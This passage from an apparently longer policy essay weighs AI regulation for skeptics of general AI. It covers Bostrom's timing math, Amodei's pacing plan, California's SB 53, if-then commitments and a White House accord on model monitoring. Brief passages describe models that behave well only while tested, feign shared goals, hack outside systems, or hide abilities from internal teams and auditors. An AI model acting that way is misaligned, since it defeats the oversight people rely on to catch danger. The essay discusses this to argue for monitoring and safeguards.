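With q at 5%, restrictions that remove a tenth of the risk prevent more deaths than they cause if p is above about 0.2%. If they remove only a fiftieth, p has to be above 3%. If they remove a hundredth, they cause more deaths than they prevent at any value of p. People who doubt that general AI is coming therefore have good reason to oppose broad rules on today's products. Their doubt gives them much less reason to oppose a rule that affects only attempts to build general AI, because they think those attempts will fail with or without the rule.

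### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than colonizing space sooner. It estimates how many people could live if humanity spread through the reachable universe, a number so large that even a second's delay wastes an enormous number of possible lives. But the opportunity will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of it, while extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

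That answer depends on giving full weight to people who may never exist, and on humanity surviving for an extremely long time, which Thorstad's result gives reason to doubt. In 2026 Bostrom asked what would be best for people alive now. He argued that they will all die without some medical breakthrough, so building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart disease than like Russian roulette.

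He assumed that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If a success would bring only 20 extra years instead, x has to be below 33%.

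That compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. If safety research lowers the risk each year, waiting may be better, although people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best delay gives the results below.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 2% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
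| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Each percentage is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Waiting achieves little when research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast.

A skeptic doesn't have to accept that success would bring 1,400 years of life. Pinker's point that experiments take time applies to medicine as much as to physics, and testing whether a drug adds a thousand years to people's lives would take a very long trial. The best delay depends heavily on this assumption. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, it is eight months if success brings 1,400 years of life, but almost 11 years if it brings only 60.

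The formula also gives a strong reason to prepare. If the starting risk is 20% and safety research lowers it by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk is about 19%. If research lowers it by 50% a year, they should wait about two years longer and launch when the risk is about 3%. Faster research removes most of the danger in that extra time, while slow research would remove much less.

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after companies have a system capable of general AI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the real system. An earlier pause might achieve nothing and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. It might also push the work into military programs or less careful countries, or let computing power build up, so that progress jumps when it resumes. Some of these dangers depend on who pauses. A company that uses part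 of its lead to do extra tests needs no new agency to police it, but a rival will soon catch up. A worldwide ban could last much longer, perhaps forever.

The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that the paper leaves out factors needed to decide which timing is best overall. One of them is the future of humanity, which was the reason Bostrom was so patient in 2003. His two answers are consistent because they count different people's interests. Nobody can judge a long pause, then, without deciding how much future generations matter, whereas the interests of Americans alive today can be enough to justify the $10 billion program.

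### Amodei, Sacks and who sets the pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He nevertheless argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up.

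*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei, who now wants to act, considers the 2023 letter calling for a pause premature. In his view, the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, a pause in 2023 would have had all the drawbacks of delay and made AI little safer, which is the best argument against acting early.

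On November 30, Amodei published a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing the frontier generally. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) notes that Anthropic has already adopted some of these measures voluntarily, and that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm elsewhere.

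Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios, meaning that a company is using the law to protect itself from competitors. In September he had told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue companies whose products harm them. He also thinks the companies should slow down if they are worried, without asking the government for anything (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

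People who want regulation distrust Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for profit makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think Amodei should decide how fast every company develops AI.

Amodei's motives matter less than which companies the rules would burden. Sacks's charge is most plausible for the audits and risk assessments, because a large company can pay for those more easily than a small one. If Congress sets the threshold too low, Anthropic could gain from these requirements even if Amodei is sincere. The charge is weaker for the speed limit, because a 90-day wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model by giving its rivals time to catch up. For now, that company may well be Anthropic.

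The speed limit also does the harm described above, because it delays general AI. If general AI is four generations of models away and each generation adds a 90-day wait, it arrives about a year later. On the earlier assumptions, that delay leads to 6 million more deaths if general AI is coming, and it is worthwhile for someone who puts q at 5% if the waits remove more than 1.5% of the risk. The waits might do that if they are used for careful testing, but not if everybody spends them preparing the next training run.

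Liability is a reasonable tool for preventing ordinary accidents, because it lets companies find the cheapest way to be safe. It does much less to prevent catastrophes. No one would be left to sue after an accident that killed everyone. Even in a smaller catastrophe, a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so it has little reason to care whether the accident would cost ten times its value or a thousand times.

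### When the rules come late

People who oppose early rules often assume that later ones would be wiser, which is likely if the years in between are quiet, as they were between SB 1047 and SB 53. But after a disaster, legislators tend to act quickly and harshly. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after September 11. The German reactor closures, the best-measured example of excessive caution in this section, also followed a disaster. The German government had decided in the autumn of 2010 to keep its reactors running for longer, but it reversed that decision within days of the Fukushima accident.

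Someone who dislikes heavy regulation may therefore have a good reason to support a modest law now. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 20% chance of happening and would lead to a panicked law that costs 100, so the expected cost of that law is 20. If a modest law costs 5 and halves the chance of the accident, the total expected cost falls to 15, with 5 from the modest law and 10 from the panicked one. The modest law is worthwhile even before counting the harm from the accident itself. This argument fails if the modest law costs more than 10 or does nothing to prevent accidents.

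Thierer could reply that a modest law may be the first of many. That does happen, and agencies that gain one power usually ask for another. But rejecting every law doesn't remove the demand for regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that members of the incoming Congress want heavy-handed rules, while the president can veto them. Londono sees this as a chance to pass light rules.

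## Measures that make sense whether or not the skeptics are right

A rule can be light enough for libertarians to accept and still achieve nothing. A government that doesn't know whether the skeptics are right needs measures it won't regret in either case, and four questions help to find them:

- How little does the measure cost if general AI doesn't arrive?
- How much of the risk does it remove if general AI does arrive?
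- How easily can a government undo it?
- Does it help people find out whether the skeptics are right?

The first two questions are about C and e in the break-even formula, and the third is about how long a mistake keeps costing money. The fourth matters because a better chance of warning lowers the expected cost of waiting. In the earlier example, that cost was 50 − 49.5w, where w was the chance that a usable warning comes in time if the danger is real. If monitoring raises w from 50% to 60%, the expected cost of waiting falls by about 5, which is half the price of preparing.

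The table scores eight measures as 0 (poor), 1 (fair) or 2 (good). The scores are rough judgments, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

| Measure | Cheap if skeptics are right | Effective if they are wrong | Reversible | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Incident reporting | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside testing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Whistleblower protection | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
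| Security of model weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Emergency powers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Licensing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A pause | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

It would be a mistake to add up the rows, because a measure with no effect is worthless however cheap it is.

Safety research is cheap, since even the $10 billion program costs $29 per American. It gets 1 for effect because it hasn't solved the core problem and some of it may bring general AI sooner. A government can stop paying for it at any time. Researchers slowly learn from it how dangerous AI systems are, but they learn less about when general AI will come.

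Incident reporting requires companies to tell a government when something goes badly wrong, such as an AI agent breaking into another firm's computers. Filing a report costs little, and a legislature can easily repeal the requirement. Reports only help prevent later incidents, so they are no use if the first serious one kills everybody. But forecasters badly need a record of small failures to estimate q.

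Outside testing before release can delay a useful product, and the expense is hardest on small firms. Testers catch faults that a company has missed or would rather ignore, though a model that detects a test may behave well only until the test ends. Mandatory testing also creates an industry that benefits from the rule, which makes the rule harder to repeal. The main advantage of testing is the information it provides, because tests measure the abilities that skeptics doubt.

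Whistleblower laws protect employees who report danger or wrongdoing. They impose almost no burden when there is nothing to report, and a legislature can repeal them. But they work only if somebody knows about the danger and dares to speak, and nobody can count on that. Employees do sometimes see trouble coming. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

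A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies would pay for protection against ordinary thieves anyway, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs much more and slows down their own researchers. Good security stops a reckless group from stealing a dangerous model, and may stop the model from copying itself elsewhere, but it doesn't make the model safe when its owner runs it. A company can't take back its weights once it publishes them, so guarding them keeps open the choice to publish later, though it provides no evidence about whether the skeptics are right.

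Emergency powers would let a government order a company to stop training a model or to shut one down. Few other measures could do as much after a real warning, and these powers have few drawbacks while unused. But an official might use them on a false alarm, or against a company the government dislikes. A government can easily lift an order but seldom gives up the power to issue one, and nobody learns anything about AI from a power that goes unused.

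Under licensing, a company needs a regulator's permission to train or release a powerful model. Licensing gets 0 for cost because it delays useful products and shields companies that already have licenses, and 0 for reversibility because those companies would fight to keep it. It gets 2 for effect because the regulator can refuse permission, although this power is worth much less if the regulator has no reliable test. The regulator would see evidence about every new model, but mostly evidence that applicants chose to submit.

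A pause scores 0 for cost because the models it would hold back also write software and help doctors. It could remove a lot of risk if rival countries joined it and researchers used the time well. A government can end a pause, but can't reverse the deaths of people who were waiting for a treatment it delayed. A pause also delays finding out whether the skeptics are right, since nobody can test the next models until they are built.

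No measure is among both the cheapest and the most effective. The cheap ones mostly help people notice a danger, while the most effective ones let a government respond to it.

### California's report and the law that followed

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three scholars to help the state find a better approach. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. They took no side on any bill. They wrote that they were uncertain whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks would prove right, but that if those people are right, the stakes and harms of inaction now are "extremely high."

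That sentence sums up the argument for preparing, and its writers didn't commit themselves to a high probability. It doesn't say how likely the "if" clause is to come true or what action would achieve, so a government can't use it to decide how much to do.

Bommasani and colleagues also defended acting before anyone has seen the harm. They pointed out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The analogy shows that a good theory counts as evidence, but not that anyone has a good theory of AI. Physicists had measured how uranium and plutonium split before the first nuclear test in 1945, yet when scientists at the test ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion, their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual figure was a little over 20,000 tons. Nobody has made comparable measurements of how an AI might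 escape human control.

The historical cases they collected are more useful. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It spread beyond his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had known about the weak security for years. The design dated from when the network was small and its users trusted each other, and later engineers had to work around it. Tobacco companies hid their own research on the harm of smoking. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming quite accurately while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. The tobacco companies and ExxonMobil knew more than the government did, which is a good reason to make AI companies disclose what they know.

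A skeptic could object to the choice of cases, because the dangers in the three longer ones all turned out to be real, and the three shorter ones, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, are about rules that turned out well. Germany's reactors would have been a useful seventh case to balance the selection. Still, the seat belt is a good model for a precaution with little downside, because it doesn't slow the car down.

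The recommendations follow from this history. Bommasani and colleagues wanted narrowly targeted rules that weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and policy that draws on simulations and past cases as well as harm already done. They advised legislators to consider early choices carefully because they are hard to change later, and to reward good safety practice while letting outsiders verify it. They called for more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and independent testers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. They also asked legislators to set thresholds to suit each rule's purpose and keep updating them. Most of these measures are in the cheap half of the table, and several would produce evidence, which was scarce in 2025. Major developers scored an average of only 31% that year for openness about how they reduced risks, and it was often unclear whether leading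 companies followed basic practices for protecting their model weights.

Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of the most capable models, called "frontier" models. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. Before releasing a new model, developers must publish a report on its uses and risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 and has no rigid testing regime.

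Judged by the four questions, SB 53 is a good law with a modest effect. It requires companies to publish a plan but doesn't require the plan to be good. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with tens of billions in revenue would hardly notice. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could name only two companies publicly known to be frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be large enough for the strictest duties. Companies rarely reveal how much computing power they use, so outsiders struggle to tell who has to comply.

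The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including unreleased ones. If AI starts doing most of the research at an AI company, those summaries could give officials an early sign of it. The public won't see the summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

### Promises that depend on what AI can do

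People who disagree about whether AI will develop a dangerous ability may still be able to agree on what to do if it does. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out this idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In a follow-up that December, Karnofsky (2024) described the general commitment as a promise that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if needed. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure customers couldn't get it to do so.

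Suppose a strict set of safeguards would cost $100 billion. A government that imposes them today pays the full amount. If it instead commits to imposing them only when a certain ability appears, the expected cost depends on how likely that is. A skeptic who puts the chance at 5% would expect the safeguards to cost $5 billion, plus perhaps $1 billion for testing.

The idea spread quickly. Hinton, Bengio and others recommended it in *Science* in 2024, and *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would extend it to the most powerful countries, which would check one another's compliance. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that a group of academics who wanted "evidence-based policy" proposed almost the same thing, a blueprint that pairs conditions that may arise with possible responses.

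Like waiting, these promises work only if a test finds the ability before it does damage and people then keep their word. One respondent to the treaty proposal asked whether countries would "race to the brink" and hope they could stop. That worry is fair, because the safeguards have to be ready by the time the test comes back positive.

Bommasani and colleagues recount that by mid-2025 several companies were close to their own thresholds. OpenAI said in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic said in February that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the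 model needed them.

That last case is encouraging, because Anthropic acted before it had proof. But it also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When that is unclear, a company in a hurry may choose not to act.

The same problem came up in November 2026, with a threshold for something much closer to general AI. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI itself speeds up, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it based its conclusion that it had met this threshold on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The main advantage of including expectations is that it gives earlier warning than Etzioni's canaries, but it relies on the company's own forecast,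 which outsiders can't easily check. Passing a threshold also doesn't make anyone safer until the company does something different as a result.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a harsher criticism. It imagines the promises people might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI showed what looked like deceptive behavior or pretended to share its developers' goals. AI models have since done or nearly done everything on its list, and nobody paused. The essay concludes that companies should pause now. That doesn't quite follow, because people may have learned that a lie in a laboratory test is less alarming than it sounded in 2020. But a company can use each new discovery as an excuse to weaken its promise, so a promise that only the company can enforce is weak protection. Putting the threshold into law would help if someone other than the company decides when a model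 has reached it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy, and they would rather make society able to withstand harm than restrict who can build AI. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect businesses, hospitals and governments to take decades to adopt a new method after it is invented, because these institutions have to redesign their work and learn when to trust the machines. That would leave time to find and fix problems. People would keep control in familiar ways, such as limiting what a system can access, monitoring it and auditing it.

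Resilience here means the ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, an AI asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it will be used as an advertisement or a scam, so restricting the AI is a clumsy way to prevent fraud. Email filters and banks' fraud checks work better, and they also stop scams that people write themselves. Likewise, programmers can use AI to find and repair flaws in their software before criminals exploit them. These defenses are useful even if AI never improves again.

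They oppose "nonproliferation," which means keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands. They think the falling cost of building models will make nonproliferation very hard to enforce, and that a world that depends on a few companies has fewer defenses if one of them makes a mistake. This is a good argument about fraud and hacking, where defenders need the same tools as attackers and have many chances to learn.

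Resilience is a much weaker answer to human extinction, the danger that most worries Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents. Humanity can't recover from extinction, so resilience only helps if it stops the damage earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that no AI should have enough power to cause such damage. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their view that people can control AI well enough without making its goals safe, and the view that people needn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate. Both sides are guessing about machines nobody has built, but the second objection is stronger because some preparation takes decades.

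In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027*'s is hard to find. For example, keeping AI in a few hands might prevent a disaster if superintelligence is near, but would leave society more fragile if it isn't. Doing this halfway may bring only the drawbacks.

### What both sides accepted

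Still, the two groups found some common ground. In July 2025, Kapoor attended a workshop with one of the people who wrote *AI 2027* and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of a joint essay, which he and the two groups published in November. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists 11 points of agreement.

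Five are about what AI will be like. AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI," meaning systems that can do almost everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. If people build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the world won't be normal at all. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing tests. But in 2029 it may still fail at simple chores, such as booking a flight to Paris. It will be at least as important as the internet.

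The other six bear on policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should invest in research.
- AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centers.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers need more protection.
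- Governments should build up the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- The spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good.
- A burst of rapid progress inside a company that keeps it secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Some of the forecasts have held up poorly. In 2025, all the authors thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI wouldn't independently discover new science by then. A year later, AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics, and the *AI 2027* group had moved its forecast dates much closer. The policy points have held up better because none of them depended on the dates. This is the best evidence that people won't regret these measures.

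The agreed measures don't include licensing, a pause or emergency powers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to manage the effects of AI even if alignment stays unsolved, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect those controls to fail once AI becomes much more capable than people.

A footnote to the essay quotes Narayanan and Kapoor saying that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI). Few skeptics have named such a clear sign that would count against their view. Anthropic's threshold concerns an early form of recursive self-improvement. Meeting it doesn't require AI to run the whole process by itself, so it falls short of what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but it is a good reason to watch that process closely.

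### The White House Accord

In the United States, the national policy closest to this common ground is a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and goals during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees their findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

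The Accord had no deadlines at first. On December 3 the companies agreed to form the safety teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for the board committee to meet by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

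Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step, which is a sign of how little burden it imposes.

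It may also do very little. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow task and publish a favorable report. The Accord does leave this gap, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and strict standards might bring her business.

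### Whether cheap measures are strong enough

Suppose a government adopts five cheap measures and each removes 5% of whatever risk is left. Together they remove about 23% of the risk. If a skeptic puts p and q at 5% each, that reduction is worth about $1.9 trillion to Americans, far more than the measures cost. But if general AI does arrive, the measures lower the chance of catastrophe only from 5% to about 3.9%, which is still unacceptably high.

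Even this may be too hopeful, because the measures can fail together. An AI that hides its abilities from a company's own team may also hide them from the auditor, leaving no incident to report and nothing for a whistleblower to disclose.

Modest measures could still be enough if they revealed the danger early and somebody then took stronger action. That is a reason to pair them with emergency powers. A skeptic would give up little by accepting such powers if the law set narrow conditions for using them. The Accord doesn't include them. If an auditor finds in 2027 that a model is concealing what it can do, the finding goes to a committee of the company's own board, and the Accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop the model.
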